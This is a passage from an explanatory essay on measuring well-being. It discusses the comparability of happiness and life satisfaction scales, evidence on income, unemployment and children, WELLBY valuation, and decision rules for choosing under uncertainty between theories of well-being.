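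Group B has more people in the top category and fewer in the bottom one, so its average is higher whatever numbers we give the three answers. But people within a category aren't all equally happy. Researchers often assume that happiness follows a bell curve in each group, and that people move up a category when their happiness passes one of two thresholds. If we set the thresholds at 0 and 1, the percentages imply an average of 0.50 for group A and 0.60 for group B. They also imply that happiness varies more in group B, with a standard deviation of 0.68 compared with 0.59 in group A.

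The wider spread means that the unhappiest 13 per cent or so of group B are worse off than the unhappiest 13 per cent of group A. A relabelling that gives enough weight to misery will therefore put group A ahead. Bond and Lang replace each level of happiness X with −e^(−cX), where a larger c gives more weight to low levels. If μ is a group's average and σ its standard deviation, the new average is

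−e^(−cμ + c²σ²/2).

With c = 2, this is about −0.75 for group A and −0.77 for group B, so group A is now happier. Two bell curves with different spreads always cross, so some relabelling of this kind can reverse the ranking whenever the spreads differ, as they almost always do.

Bond and Lang reversed many published findings in this way, including the finding that children make people less happy. They accept that tying the scale to an outcome such as suicide would fix the labels, but different outcomes might produce different labels. Researchers could instead rule out implausible labels. Bond and Lang object that people's views about what is plausible will depend on how much they think money adds to happiness, which is one of the things the surveys are supposed to establish.

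### Whether people use equal steps

The relabelling in the example is extreme, making the step from −1 to 0 worth about 55 times as much as the step from 1 to 2. A hedonist who thinks pleasures and pains come in real amounts can ask whether the steps really differ by anything like that much.

In *The comparability of subjective scales*, Plant argues that there are good reasons to reject the assumptions behind Bond and Lang's reversals. He argues that respondents want researchers to understand them, so they interpret the scale in the way others are most likely to share. On a scale from 0 to 10, the obvious interpretation is that the steps are equal. This is a plausible account of what cooperative people would try to do, but they may not succeed.

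Kaiser and Vendrik offered a test in *How threatening are transformations of happiness scales to subjective wellbeing research*. For each point on the scale, they compare the share of each group that answers above it. If one group has the larger share at every point, no relabelling of the answers can put the other group ahead. The two towns fail this test, because the first has more people above 5 and the second has more above 7. Groups A and B pass it. Bond and Lang can still reverse the ranking of A and B, but only by making assumptions about differences within each category. Kaiser and Vendrik regard those assumptions as speculative.

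More direct evidence comes from Kaiser and Lepinteur (2026), in *Measuring the Unmeasurable?*. They had 1,127 people in Britain and the United States answer the life satisfaction question and then place the numbers from 0 to 10 along a line, to show how far apart they had taken them to be. The sliders started in random positions, so nobody could produce equal steps by leaving them alone. Kaiser and Lepinteur measured each person's departure from equal steps by

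C = standard deviation of the gaps / largest possible standard deviation.

C is 0 if all the gaps are equal and 1 if a single gap takes up the whole line. Among people who passed the attention and comprehension checks, the average C was 0.17 after adjustments. About 36 per cent said they had intended exactly equal steps, and very few scored above 0.5. Three other methods mostly gave averages between 0.12 and 0.17. In one of them, people rated their own height from 0 to 10 and then reported it in ordinary units.

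Kaiser and Lepinteur call this mild, but it is enough to matter to a maximiser. The example of the two programmes, where five steps are worth 1.5 units each and five are worth 0.5, also gives a C of 0.17. But people in their survey departed from equal steps in different places, so the departures should partly cancel in a large group. The slider task also relies on people knowing how they use the scale, and someone who has just seen evenly spaced numbers may be inclined to say the steps were equal.

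Kaiser and Lepinteur then recalculated 28,522 estimates from 73 published papers. About 60 per cent of them could change direction under some relabelling, but only 25 per cent could under a relabelling with a C below about 0.2. Many of these estimates were for control variables that made no clear difference. Relabellings with a C below about 0.2 reversed almost none of the papers' statistically significant main findings.

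The sizes of effects were much less secure. In American data on the ladder of life, unemployment goes with a score 0.66 points lower, and each unit of the logarithm of income with a score 0.40 points higher. If the ladder's steps are equally spaced, an unemployed person would need about $226,000 a year in extra income to make up the difference. Relabellings with a C of up to 0.2 give figures from $186,000 to $312,000. That range matters to an official deciding how much to spend on preventing unemployment, though not to a researcher who only wants to know whether unemployment is bad for people.

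### Whether one person's 7 is another's

In *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* (2023), Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues looked for differences in how people use rating scales by asking questions that should have the same answer for everyone. For example, 3,358 people recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks rated how dark a circle was from 0 to 100. If two people gave the same circle different numbers, they were probably using the scale differently.

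Each person's ratings were roughly a straight-line function of everyone else's, so two numbers can describe how she uses the scale. One shifts all her answers up or down, and the other stretches or squeezes them. Suppose the average person rates three circles 30, 50 and 70, and Ann rates them 50, 60 and 70. Then

Ann's rating = 35 + 0.5 × the average person's rating.

If Ann rates her life satisfaction at 65, her answer corresponds to 60 on the average person's scale. If a new job raises her answer to 70, the gain corresponds to 10 points on that scale. An official who counted it as 5 would underestimate how much the job raised her life satisfaction.

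The researchers found large differences of this kind, some of them related to age, education and other characteristics. Correcting for these differences and for random errors in answering cut the variance in people's well-being scores by more than half. Much of the apparent inequality in well-being may therefore come from the way people answer. The correction did little to change which groups had higher life satisfaction, but it changed several results about anxiety.

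The method relies on people using numbers the same way when they rate their lives as when they rate circles. The researchers estimate that about three fifths of the differences in scale use are common to all kinds of question, so the correction misses the rest. In a second survey, a median of seven weeks later, nearly 90 per cent of the variation in how people stretch the scale seemed to persist, but only about half of the variation in how they shift it. Comparing the same person's answers over time therefore doesn't fully remove the problem.

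In comments on the paper for a March workshop, Kaiser (2026) said the modest effect on most results would be good news if it held more widely, but nobody yet knew whether it would hold in other cultures or in the large surveys most researchers use. The Unjournal's *Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Well-Being* (2025), an evaluation by two outside reviewers, also treats the findings as interim, because Benjamin and his co-authors are preparing an update.

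Happiness researchers can avoid part of the problem by comparing a person's feelings only with each other. Kahneman and Krueger proposed measuring the share of time in which a person's strongest feeling is negative. A woman who never uses the top of the scale and one who uses all of it can both say whether they felt more worried than cheerful. But this measure treats mild boredom and agony alike, so anyone who cares how intense pain is would also need a measure of intensity.

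### How closely happiness and satisfaction agree

In most surveys, people's life satisfaction and their feelings correlate at about 0.4 to 0.5. If both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.4 means that the happier of two randomly chosen people is also the more satisfied one about 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Noise in the measures hides some of the agreement. If we correct for it using the results from Krueger and Schkade's repeated survey, the correlation becomes

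0.4 / √(0.59 × 0.64) ≈ 0.65,

and the two measures agree about 73 per cent of the time. The correction assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. A passing good mood could raise both, in which case the true correlation would be lower. Even the corrected figure leaves a lot of room for disagreement, and some of it follows a pattern.

### Income

Kahneman and Deaton (2010) analysed more than 450,000 answers to a daily Gallup survey in the United States. Each doubling of income went with roughly the same rise in people's place on the ladder. Their feelings on the previous day also improved with income, but only up to about $75,000 a year. A high earner therefore seemed to have reason to earn more to move up the ladder, but little reason to do so to feel happier.

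Killingsworth (2021) found no such limit in about 1.7 million experience-sampling reports, made on a continuous scale by 33,391 employed Americans. Both happiness and life satisfaction kept rising with the logarithm of income, and happiness rose just as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

Killingsworth and Kahneman then reanalysed the data together, with Barbara Mellers as mediator (2023). They found that both earlier studies were partly right. Among the least happy 15 to 20 per cent of people, happiness rose with income up to about $100,000 and then levelled off. Among everyone else it kept rising, and in the happiest group it rose faster above $100,000. The 2010 survey had asked yes-or-no questions about feelings, and most people already gave the most favourable answers, so it could measure a fall in unhappiness but not a rise in happiness among people who were already happy.

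So income raises both scores, but apparently not equally. In the joint study, typical happiness was only about 5 points out of 100 higher at $250,000 than at $15,000. Kaiser and Lepinteur's estimate for the ladder implies a difference of 0.40 × ln(250/15), or about 1.1 points out of 10, even after adjusting for education and other characteristics. That is about twice as large a share of the scale, though people may spread their answers more widely on one scale than on the other. By the same estimate, a woman choosing between the two jobs would be only 0.22 points higher on the ladder with a household income of $140,000 than with $80,000, and she could easily lose that much through lack of sleep.

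These figures compare people with different incomes, and happier people may simply earn more. Lindqvist, Östling and Cesarini (2020) avoided this problem by studying Swedish lottery players years after they won. Larger prizes made people more satisfied with their lives for over a decade, but had significantly smaller effects on their happiness and mental health. The happiness question asked for an overall judgement, so it may not have measured how the winners felt from day to day. Still, the result makes it more likely that money raises satisfaction more than happiness.

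### Unemployment

Unemployed people are much less satisfied with their lives. In the papers that Kaiser and Lepinteur reanalysed, unemployment lowered scores by 0.39 standard deviations on average, more than twice the difference associated with one unit of log income.

Knabe, Rätzel, Schöb and Weimann (2010) used the day reconstruction method with employed and unemployed people in Germany. The unemployed were less satisfied with their lives and felt worse during the same activities, but their average happiness over the day was no different. Work was one of the less pleasant ways to spend time, and the unemployed could use those hours for something else. Suppose an employed man spends 8 hours at work with a happiness of 2 and 8 hours at leisure with a happiness of 4, while an unemployed man spends all 16 hours at leisure with a happiness of 3. The unemployed man enjoys his leisure less, but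 both men average 3.

If this is right, a government that maximised happiness would have much less reason to prevent unemployment than one that maximised life satisfaction. One survey is not enough to support such a disturbing conclusion. People who lose their jobs differ from those who keep them and, like Read's party guest, may leave a constant worry out of their ratings. Krueger and Mueller (2012) followed unemployed people in the United States and found that their sadness fell when they returned to work.

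The measured gap in satisfaction may also be larger than the real one. UCLA Anderson Review reports that unemployed people answer with their present misery in mind, while people with jobs tend to consider a longer period. An employed woman having a terrible year might still rate her satisfaction at 60 or 70 out of 100 because she expects it to pass.

### Children and countries

Findings about parents' feelings depend heavily on which feelings researchers ask about. In the 2004 study that introduced the day reconstruction method, 909 employed women in Texas rated their positive feelings while looking after their children at 3.86 out of 6. This was slightly higher than their rating for working (3.62) and lower than their ratings for watching television (4.19) and socialising after work (4.59). Deaton and Stone (2014) found that Americans with children at home felt both more joy and more stress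 than other people.

There is hardly any difference on the ladder. In Kaiser and Lepinteur's analysis, having children goes with a score 0.05 points higher, but each extra member of the household goes with a score 0.04 points lower, so the two nearly cancel out for someone whose first child adds one person to the household. On average, neither measure gives an adult much reason to have children or to avoid it. But a couple who especially dislike stress might reasonably give it more weight than either average does.

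Country rankings can shift more depending on the measure. Diener, Ng and colleagues (2010) ranked 89 countries on the ladder and on people's positive feelings. Denmark came 1st on the ladder and 7th for positive feelings, Israel came 11th and 61st, and Costa Rica came 18th and 4th. Richer countries generally did better on the ladder, while positive feelings were more closely linked to friends, respect and the chance to use one's skills. A government wanting to copy the most successful countries would therefore choose different ones depending on its target. It would also have to allow for differences in how people in each country use the scale, which might explain some of the gaps.

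### Turning satisfaction into a unit of value

Economists comparing policies often count *WELLBYs*. One WELLBY is one point of life satisfaction on a 0 to 10 scale, for one person, for one year. If a programme raises 200 people's satisfaction by half a point for two years, it produces 200 × 0.5 × 2 = 200 WELLBYs.

The UK Treasury's 2021 guidance on well-being recommends valuing a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, with a range from £10,000 to £16,000. The lower figure is based on the value the government already gave a year in good health, and the higher one on estimates of how much income raises life satisfaction. At the central value, the programme would be worth £2.6 million. Kaiser and Lepinteur still cited the guidance in June 2026 as their example of government use.

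The higher figure relies on estimates of how much income raises satisfaction, so it shares their problems. If Barrington-Leigh is right that researchers have underestimated this effect, people need less extra money to gain a point of satisfaction, and a price based on the older estimates is too high.

The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that Plant founded, uses WELLBYs to compare charities. In *To WELLBY or not to WELLBY*, McGuire, Dupret and Plant (2025) argue that the unit can capture benefits beyond health and income. They say mental health gets more weight in WELLBYs than in measures of income or in disability-adjusted life years, which count the healthy years people lose to illness and early death. The institute has recommended StrongMinds and Friendship Bench, two charities that treat depression in Africa.

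Studies of such charities often measure depression, not life satisfaction, so the institute has to convert depression scores into life satisfaction points. If therapy improves depression scores by 0.5 standard deviations, and a standard deviation of life satisfaction is about 2.2 points, the conversion gives a gain of 1.1 points. This assumes that therapy changes people's judgements of their lives as much as it changes their moods and symptoms. The evidence on income and unemployment is a reason to check that assumption for each kind of programme.

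Comparisons with life-saving charities depend even more on the neutral point, which Kaiser lists among the field's open problems. Suppose a charity saves someone who will live another 30 years with a satisfaction of 6. It has produced 180 WELLBYs if 0 is neutral, but only 30 if 5 is. A therapy programme that produced 100 WELLBYs for the same cost would be worse than the charity if 0 is neutral and much better if 5 is. The Unjournal's *Wellbeing Measures* workshop in March 2026 covered related questions, raised by the charity adviser Founders Pledge, about converting between WELLBYs and health measures.

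Plant wrote in 2025 that he knew of no analysis of how priorities would change if decision-makers used happiness instead of life satisfaction. None seems to have appeared since. Kaiser and Lepinteur's collection can't be used for one, because they selected papers in which people judged their lives and left out measures of momentary feelings.

The choice of target could change what a government funds. Suppose it can afford either to find jobs for 100 unemployed people or to treat 100 people for chronic pain. If the gap on the ladder reflects the effect of unemployment, and a point on the ladder is worth a point of satisfaction, the jobs would produce 66 WELLBYs in a year. Suppose the pain treatment would raise satisfaction by 0.4 points each, or 40 WELLBYs, and also make most of the patients' waking hours more pleasant. The government should then fund the jobs if it wants to maximise satisfaction,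 but the pain treatment if it wants to maximise happiness and the German results hold. To find out how often this conflict arises with real programmes, researchers would have to record both measures in the same trials.

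## Choosing when it is uncertain which target is right

A government may have to choose between jobs and pain treatment before anyone has settled whether satisfaction or happiness matters more. What it should do depends on whether officials are unsure which theory of well-being is true, unsure what a particular person wants, or aware that people want different things.

These situations are easy to confuse because the same numbers can describe all of them. In this invented example, the official can offer each of 100 people one of three programmes. Programme A trains them for better-paid work, B treats their poor sleep and C gives them therapy. The table shows how much each programme would raise a person's scores for a year, on scales from 0 to 10.

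| Programme | Gain in life satisfaction | Gain in happiness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Suppose the official has a credence of 0.6 that well-being consists in life satisfaction and 0.4 that it consists in happiness. Assume for now that a point of life satisfaction is worth as much as a point of happiness. Whichever theory is true, it is true of all 100 people. The expected benefit of A is 0.6 × 1.0 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68 points per person. The figure is 0.50 for B and 0.70 for C, so she should offer everyone C. If she gave A to 60 people and B to the other 40, the average expected benefit would fall to about 0.61.

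Now suppose she is sure that each person's good is whatever that person wants, and she knows which 60 people want to be satisfied with their lives and which 40 want to be happy. She should give A to the 60 and B to the 40, for an average gain of 0.92. If she can only afford one programme, C again has the highest average gain, but the majority would do better with A. She then has to decide how to share benefits between people, and her credences in theories don't help with that.

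Finally, suppose the official is helping one woman from the group and doesn't know which of the two the woman wants. If the official has to choose immediately, she should choose C. But she can ask the woman what she wants, though the answer wouldn't tell her whether hedonism is true. Choosing after an honest answer would give an expected gain of 0.92, so asking is worth 0.22 points, minus any downside of asking.

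The London School of Economics students split about 60 to 40 between satisfaction and happiness, which is evidence about what people want. Concluding from this that the life satisfaction theory has a 60 per cent chance of being true would confuse differences in what people want with uncertainty about what is valuable.

### Weighing theories by credence

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true, and the same rule can be applied to theories of well-being. They call the strength of the reasons for choosing an option its *choiceworthiness*. The expected choiceworthiness of an option is

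EC(option) = Σ pᵢ · CWᵢ(option),

where pᵢ is a person's credence in theory i and CWᵢ is the option's choiceworthiness according to that theory. When these values are comparable, she should choose the option with the highest total. If p is the official's credence in the life satisfaction theory and 1 − p her credence in hedonism, the totals are

A: 1.0p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.8p

B: 0.3p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 − 0.5p

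C: 0.7.

C is better than B if p is above 0.20, and better than A if p is below 0.625. She should therefore choose C when p is between 0.20 and 0.625, even though neither theory ranks it first.

This choice can be reasonable even though she knows for certain that some other programme is better. MacAskill (2014) gives a medical case with the same structure in *Normative Uncertainty*. A doctor thinks it equally likely that her patient has either of two conditions. One drug would completely cure the first condition but kill a patient with the second, and another drug would do the reverse. A third drug would almost completely cure either. The doctor should give the third drug, although she knows that one of the others would be slightly better, because she can't tell which one that is and the wrong one would kill the patient.

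Some philosophers accept this reasoning about facts but not about values. They think a person should do what the true theory recommends, whether or not she believes it. MacAskill and colleagues reply that people can be sensibly unsure of other necessary truths. For example, if you don't know the thousandth digit of pi, it is reasonable to pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if the digit is 7. They also point out that a person may not know whether her doubt is about facts or values. The official might hesitate over the sleep programme without knowing whether she is unsure how bad tired people feel or how much feelings matter. It would be strange if she had to work that out before she could choose.

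Krister Bykvist applies the rule to two kinds of hedonism. John Stuart Mill thought that some pleasures, such as those of art, are better in kind than others. On Mill's view, suppose an afternoon at a museum is worth 10 and an afternoon at a spa is worth 2. On Bentham's simpler view, the museum is worth 4 and the spa 5. If q is someone's credence in Mill's view, the totals are

museum: 10q + 4(1 − q) = 4 + 6q

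spa: 2q + 5(1 − q) = 5 − 3q.

The museum and the spa have equal expected value when q, the probability that Mill was right, is 1/9. So a person who is 85 per cent sure that Mill was wrong (q = 0.15) should still go to the museum, because she would lose 8 points by going to the spa if he was right and only 1 point by going to the museum if he was wrong.

The official can skip this arithmetic if one programme does better than its rivals on one theory and at least as well on the other, so she should check for that first.

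### Following a favourite theory

A simpler rule is to act on the theory one finds most plausible. Many people probably do this already when they call themselves hedonists and try to live accordingly. The official would choose B if her credence in life satisfaction were below 0.5 and A if it were above, but never C. A tiny change in her credence around 0.5 could therefore move everyone from the programme with the smallest gain in satisfaction to the one with the smallest gain in happiness.

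The rule also depends on how she counts theories. Suppose she gives hedonism a credence of 0.6 and the life satisfaction theory 0.4, so she chooses B. Then she realises that she has been counting Mill's hedonism and the simpler kind as one theory, and she finds the two equally plausible. Each now has a credence of 0.3, so the life satisfaction theory, at 0.4, becomes her favourite. She switches to A, even though both kinds of hedonism may favour B.

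MacAskill and colleagues raise this objection with an example from ethics. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman, who defended the favourite-theory rule in 2014, had suggested counting two theories as one only if a person is certain she will never face a choice on which they differ. But on that test, almost any theory splits into many versions. She could have a credence of 2 per cent in one theory and 1 per cent in each of 98 versions of its rival, and under the rule she would have to follow the theory she is 98 per cent sure is false. Gustafsson has since replied that if those versions obviously belong together, we must have some principle for grouping them, and we can use that principle in the rule. That would solve the problem in this case, but someone still has to state the principle.

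Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, found a problem that grouping theories wouldn't solve. Suppose the official gives the life satisfaction theory and hedonism a credence of 0.5 each. She knows that a new argument will soon raise her credence in one of them to 0.6, but not which. She will then choose between a bold programme and a safe one, with these values:

| Theory the argument supports | Bold programme, if well-being is life satisfaction | Bold programme, if well-being is happiness | Safe programme, on either theory |
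|---|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Happiness | 1 | 5 | 4 |

Whichever theory the argument supports, it becomes her favourite and ranks the bold programme first, so she will always choose the bold programme. But suppose well-being is in fact life satisfaction. There is then a 60 per cent chance that the argument will support life satisfaction, so by that theory the bold programme has an expected value of

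0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4.

The safe programme would give her 4 for certain. The calculation is the same if well-being is happiness. Following her favourite theory therefore leads her to adopt a plan that is worse than another available plan on both theories she takes seriously. We can see this without comparing the two theories' units, because each calculation uses only one theory's units.

She could avoid the problem by choosing a plan at the start and sticking to it. Gustafsson objects that she would then have to ignore the new argument when it arrived, and that it is hard to see why her initial opinion should bind her later. In this case the argument also determines which choice she faces, which may seem contrived, but he reaches the same result in a more complicated case without this feature.

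### Giving each theory an equal say

The official might think that satisfaction and happiness have no common unit, but still want to take both theories into account. MacAskill and colleagues propose *variance voting* for this case. Variance measures how widely a theory's values are spread around their average. The official rescales the values so that each theory has the same variance, then weights the theories by her credences as before. This is meant to stop a theory from getting more influence just because its values are written in larger numbers.

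In the example, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 0.287 for satisfaction and 0.262 for happiness. Making them equal means counting a point of happiness as about 1.09 points of satisfaction (0.287/0.262), which changes the results only slightly. The next table compares the rules, including a version of expected choiceworthiness in which a point of happiness counts double.

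| Rule | Choose B if p is below | Choose C if p is between | Choose A if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourite theory | 0.50 | never | 0.50 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, equal units | 0.20 | 0.20 and 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Expected choiceworthiness, happiness counts double | 0.33 | 0.33 and 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Variance voting | 0.21 | 0.21 and 0.65 | 0.65 |

Adding an option can change the result of variance voting, even if nobody should choose that option. Suppose someone proposes programme D, which finds people well-paid night work that raises their satisfaction by 0.7 points but lowers their happiness by 2. D is no better than C for satisfaction and far worse for happiness, so nobody should choose it. But including D greatly increases the spread in happiness, so a point of happiness is now worth only about 0.22 points of satisfaction. With equal credences, the official should now choose A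 instead of C.

MacAskill and colleagues would prefer to measure the spread over all possible options, not just the available ones, which would prevent this. That requires weighting all the possible options, and Gustafsson argues that the weights they suggest have no good justification. His objection to the favourite-theory rule also applies to variance voting if the official measures the spread over the options she has. When she can choose only between a bold and a safe programme, rescaling makes the difference between them the same size on both theories. She then always follows the more credible theory and chooses the bold programme. If she had taken the numbers in his table at face value, she would have chosen the safe programme both times.

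He concludes that any rule that doesn't compare units has this problem, unless it lets options that are no longer available affect the choice. This is a good reason to find out whether the units can be compared.

### Whether the units can be compared

Theories of well-being should be easier to compare than moral theories in general. Bykvist points out that utilitarians and followers of Kant have very different notions of value, whereas a hedonist and a desire theorist are both talking about what is good for a person and disagree only about what that consists in. It makes sense to say that pleasure has more value according to hedonism than according to a theory that treats it as neutral.

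*Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty* (Makins 2025) separates two problems with comparing value across theories. The *reference problem* is that the theories may measure different things. The *scale problem* is that, even if they measure the same kind of value, their recommendations don't settle how much of it there is, because multiplying all the values in one theory by 10 leaves its recommendations unchanged. Bykvist's point helps with the reference problem but not the scale problem.

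The museum and spa example shows how much the scale can matter. In Bykvist's numbers, Mill's view raises the museum from 4 to 10 and lowers the spa from 5 to 2, so the museum's value relative to the spa's rises by a factor of 6.25. Leaving the spa at 5 and raising the museum to 25 would give the same factor, but the break-even credence would be 1/21, or about 5 per cent. Leaving the museum at 4 and lowering the spa to 0.8 would also give that factor, but the break-even credence would be about 24 per cent. A follower of Mill who says only that higher pleasures are worth 6.25 times as much, hour for hour and at the same intensity, hasn't told us whether higher pleasures are worth more than other people think or lower pleasures are worth less.

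Philosophers have looked for a common unit in something both theories agree about. Tarsney (2017), in *Rationality and Moral Risk*, argues that comparisons should be based on the theories' content, including the justifications for their values. This works well for hedonism and an objective list that includes happiness. If both treat an hour of pleasure as good for the same reason, that hour can serve as the unit, and the list theorist can say how many such hours a friendship is worth.

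Hedonism and the life satisfaction theory have no such good in common. Jennifer Carr describes a similar case in *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, where one theory holds that happiness is the only good and another holds that virtue is. Neither theory contains an exchange rate between the two goods. Likewise, a hedonist has no reason to say how many points of satisfaction a point of happiness is worth, because she thinks satisfaction is worth nothing in itself.

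The official could set the exchange rate between the two theories by using an event that both count as a large benefit. Suppose recovering from depression raises satisfaction by 2 points and happiness by 1.5. If she treats recovery as equally good on both theories, a point of happiness is worth about 1.3 points of satisfaction. But if she instead uses relief from chronic pain, and that raises satisfaction by 0.5 points and happiness by 1, a point of happiness is worth only half a point of satisfaction. MacAskill and colleagues find the same problem when comparing utilitarianism with the view that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off. The exchange rate that makes those two theories agree about the value of saving a life depends on whose life it is.

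MacAskill has also suggested that value might be like electric charge. Physicists choose their units, but an object's charge doesn't depend on which units they choose. If value is like this, there is a correct exchange rate. We would still need a way to discover it, since we have no instrument for measuring value.

Often the official doesn't need an exact rate. If she gives the two theories equal credence, C is the best programme as long as a point of happiness is worth between 0.6 and 4 points of satisfaction. That range includes the rate of 1.3 based on recovery from depression, but not the rate of 0.5 based on pain relief, which would make A slightly better. So she can ask whether a point of happiness is worth at least 0.6 points of satisfaction, which is much easier to answer. She should work out this range before arguing about the exact rate.

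Makins tries to avoid comparing theories altogether. He suggests that a person ask how strongly she would want each option if a given theory were true. Her expected desirability for an option is

ED(option) = Σ pᵢ · d(option | theory i),

where d is the strength of that desire. All the numbers now describe one person's desires, so they have a common scale. She can use the formula for a theory that comes with no numbers, such as the Ten Commandments, since she can still imagine that it is true and consider how much she would want to obey it. Richard Bradley has objected that desires formed under different suppositions can't be compared with each other. Makins replies that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they want to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains.

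His proposal suits a person choosing for herself, who may care about things besides her own well-being. It is less suitable for an official choosing for 100 other people. If the official would care only mildly about happiness even if hedonism were true, the formula gives those people's happiness little weight, even though how much she cares about happiness doesn't affect what is good for them.

Carr has also proposed a method in which a person assigns credences directly to claims about how good an option is, rather than to whole theories. For example, she might assign a 50 per cent chance to C being worth 0.7. *Normative Uncertainty without Unjustified Value Comparisons* argues that this doesn't remove the need to justify comparisons, though it also describes a way to apply Carr's method. The objection seems right for the official, because she has to decide how satisfaction compares with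 happiness before she can say how likely it is that C is worth more than A.

### Theories that only rank, and whether the average exists

Some theories of well-being may only rank options. A list theorist might say that friendship matters more than comfort without saying how much more. One response is to use only each theory's ranking. The *Borda rule* scores an option on each theory by the number of alternatives it beats minus the number that beat it, then adds the scores, weighted by credence in each theory. In the example, C always scores 0, because on each theory it beats one programme and loses to the other. A scores 4p − 2 and B scores 2 − 4p. The rule therefore chooses A or B, as the favourite-theory rule does, except when p is exactly 0.5 and all three tie. It doesn't take into account that C is a close second on happiness, which is what made C attractive.

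In *The Hard Problem of Intertheoretic Comparisons*, Carr doubts that any sensible theory only ranks options. Her example compares giving $5,000 to a charity that prevents malaria, giving it $4,999, and bombing a school. A theory would be absurd if it ranked these without implying that the bombing is *much* worse than the other two. She proposes representing vague theories with ranges of values instead of single numbers. A list theorist could then say that a close friendship is worth between 1 and 3 points of happiness a year. If one option is best throughout the range, the vagueness doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, more than one option may be acceptable.

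A more radical doubt is that expected choiceworthiness doesn't exist. Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, claims to prove that it is undefined on very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is, and that every theory of how to decide under moral uncertainty has pathological results. The average for programme C exists only because the example has two theories, a finite number for each outcome and an agreed exchange rate. An official can often set up her problem this way by considering a short list of theories of well-being. She should then treat the result as a way of organising the views she takes seriously, since it doesn't cover every possible theory.

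### Unlikely theories with huge stakes

Expected choiceworthiness depends on how much is at stake on each theory, which is why it favours the museum even at a low credence. Makins gives an example with much larger stakes. A lottery winner is deciding whether to give money to a malaria charity or to her family. On an impartial moral view, the charity is worth 1,000 and her family 10. On a view that gives priority to relatives, the charity is worth 40 and her family 60. She gives the family view a credence of 0.6 and the impartial view 0.4, so the charity has an expected value of 424 and her family 40. The charity would still have the higher expected value if her credence in the impartial view were only 0.02.

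A theory of well-being might value an hour spent contemplating prime numbers at 100,000 points of life satisfaction. Someone who thinks this theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being true would get an expected 10 points from the hour, more than ten times as much as from any of the three programmes. She should apparently give up her other plans and think about prime numbers. Philosophers call this *swamping*, because a theory she is almost certain is false determines what she does.

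Unlikely facts raise the same problem. There might be a minuscule chance that brushing your teeth will cause an enormous disaster, and a large enough disaster would outweigh the benefit to your teeth. If we have a good reason to ignore that chance, we may have a similar reason to ignore the theory about prime numbers. One suggested reason is that brushing your teeth is equally likely to prevent a disaster, so the two chances cancel out, but this requires them to match almost exactly. If a person thinks it even slightly more likely that contemplating prime numbers is wonderful than that it is terrible, the difference multiplied by 100,000 could still be large.

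Variance voting would prevent swamping because it gives every theory's values the same spread, so a theory with a credence of 1 in 10,000 has very little influence. But equalising the spread ignores differences in how much is at stake on each theory, and those differences were a good reason to consider the less likely theory.

Some theories of well-being can't supply the figure of 100,000. Someone who thinks contemplation is the only good can compare one hour of it with another, but she can't derive from her theory how many points of life satisfaction an hour is worth, since she thinks satisfaction isn't good in itself. The exchange rate is an added assumption, and we can reject it unless someone argues for it. This reply doesn't work against a theory that shares a unit with its rivals. A follower of Mill could claim that an hour of great music is worth a million hours at a spa, while keeping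 the value of the spa fixed. Infinite values are a bigger problem, because an option that is infinitely good on one theory and infinitely bad on another has no expected value.

No particular credence separates sensible caution from swamping. But the official can at least repeat her calculation without the theories to which she gives a credence below, say, 1 per cent. If a different programme then comes out best, her original choice depends on theories she hardly believes, and she should be ready to defend that in public.

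### When a person is unsure of her own goals

People can also be unsure what they want for themselves, because they have never had to choose or have misjudged their own feelings. Suppose a woman is choosing how to live for the next ten years, and her options are a demanding, well-paid job (A), an easier job with more time for friends (B), and something in between (C). Each year, these options give her the same gains as the programmes did. She thinks it equally likely that she mainly wants to be satisfied with her life and that she mainly wants to be happy.

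If she has to decide today, C is best, with an expected gain of 0.7 a year. If she could learn what she wants before choosing, she would pick A half the time and B half the time, for an expected gain of

0.5 × 1.0 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9.

Learning her goal is therefore worth 0.2 points a year. In general, the value of learning is the expected gain from choosing with the answer minus the expected gain from choosing without it. This value is never negative if learning is free and doesn't change what she wants. It shrinks as she becomes more confident, and would be only 0.06 points a year if she were already 90 per cent sure that she wanted satisfaction.

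Weak evidence may be worth nothing. If talking to a friend could only raise her confidence in one goal or the other from 50 to 60 per cent, she would choose C whatever the friend said. Evidence that made her 90 per cent confident in one or the other would be worth about 0.14 points a year, because her choice would then depend on it.

She can *experiment* if the choice is easy to reverse. Suppose a year in the demanding job would show her which goal is really hers. She would expect a gain of 0.6 in that year, slightly less than C would give her, and 0.9 in each of the following nine years. The total is 8.7, compared with 7 if she stays with C. The experiment is worth doing unless changing jobs, and possibly changing back, would lose her more than 1.7 points. If she had only two years to plan for, the experiment would gain her just 0.1 points, so experiments make more sense early in life.

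Someone who tries a job to find out what she wants has to stay long enough for the novelty to wear off. She should also record how she feels on ordinary days, so that she doesn't have to rely on her memory of the year. Even then, some trials would change what she wants. If a year among ambitious colleagues made her care about her salary, she would have learned how that job affects people but not what she wanted before she took it.

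If she expects to find out her goal without an experiment, for instance as she gets older, she can *keep her options open*. Suppose A and B would each commit her for ten years, while she can leave C at any time, and she will know what she wants after a year. Choosing A now gives her an expected 6 points over the decade. Starting with C and then switching gives her 0.7 + 9 × 0.9 = 8.8. Even if she spent the first year in a dull job that gave her only 0.4 points by either measure, her total would be 8.5. But if she knows no more after the year than before, another year in the dull job gives her 0.3 points less than a year in C would, so she should set a date for deciding before she starts to wait.

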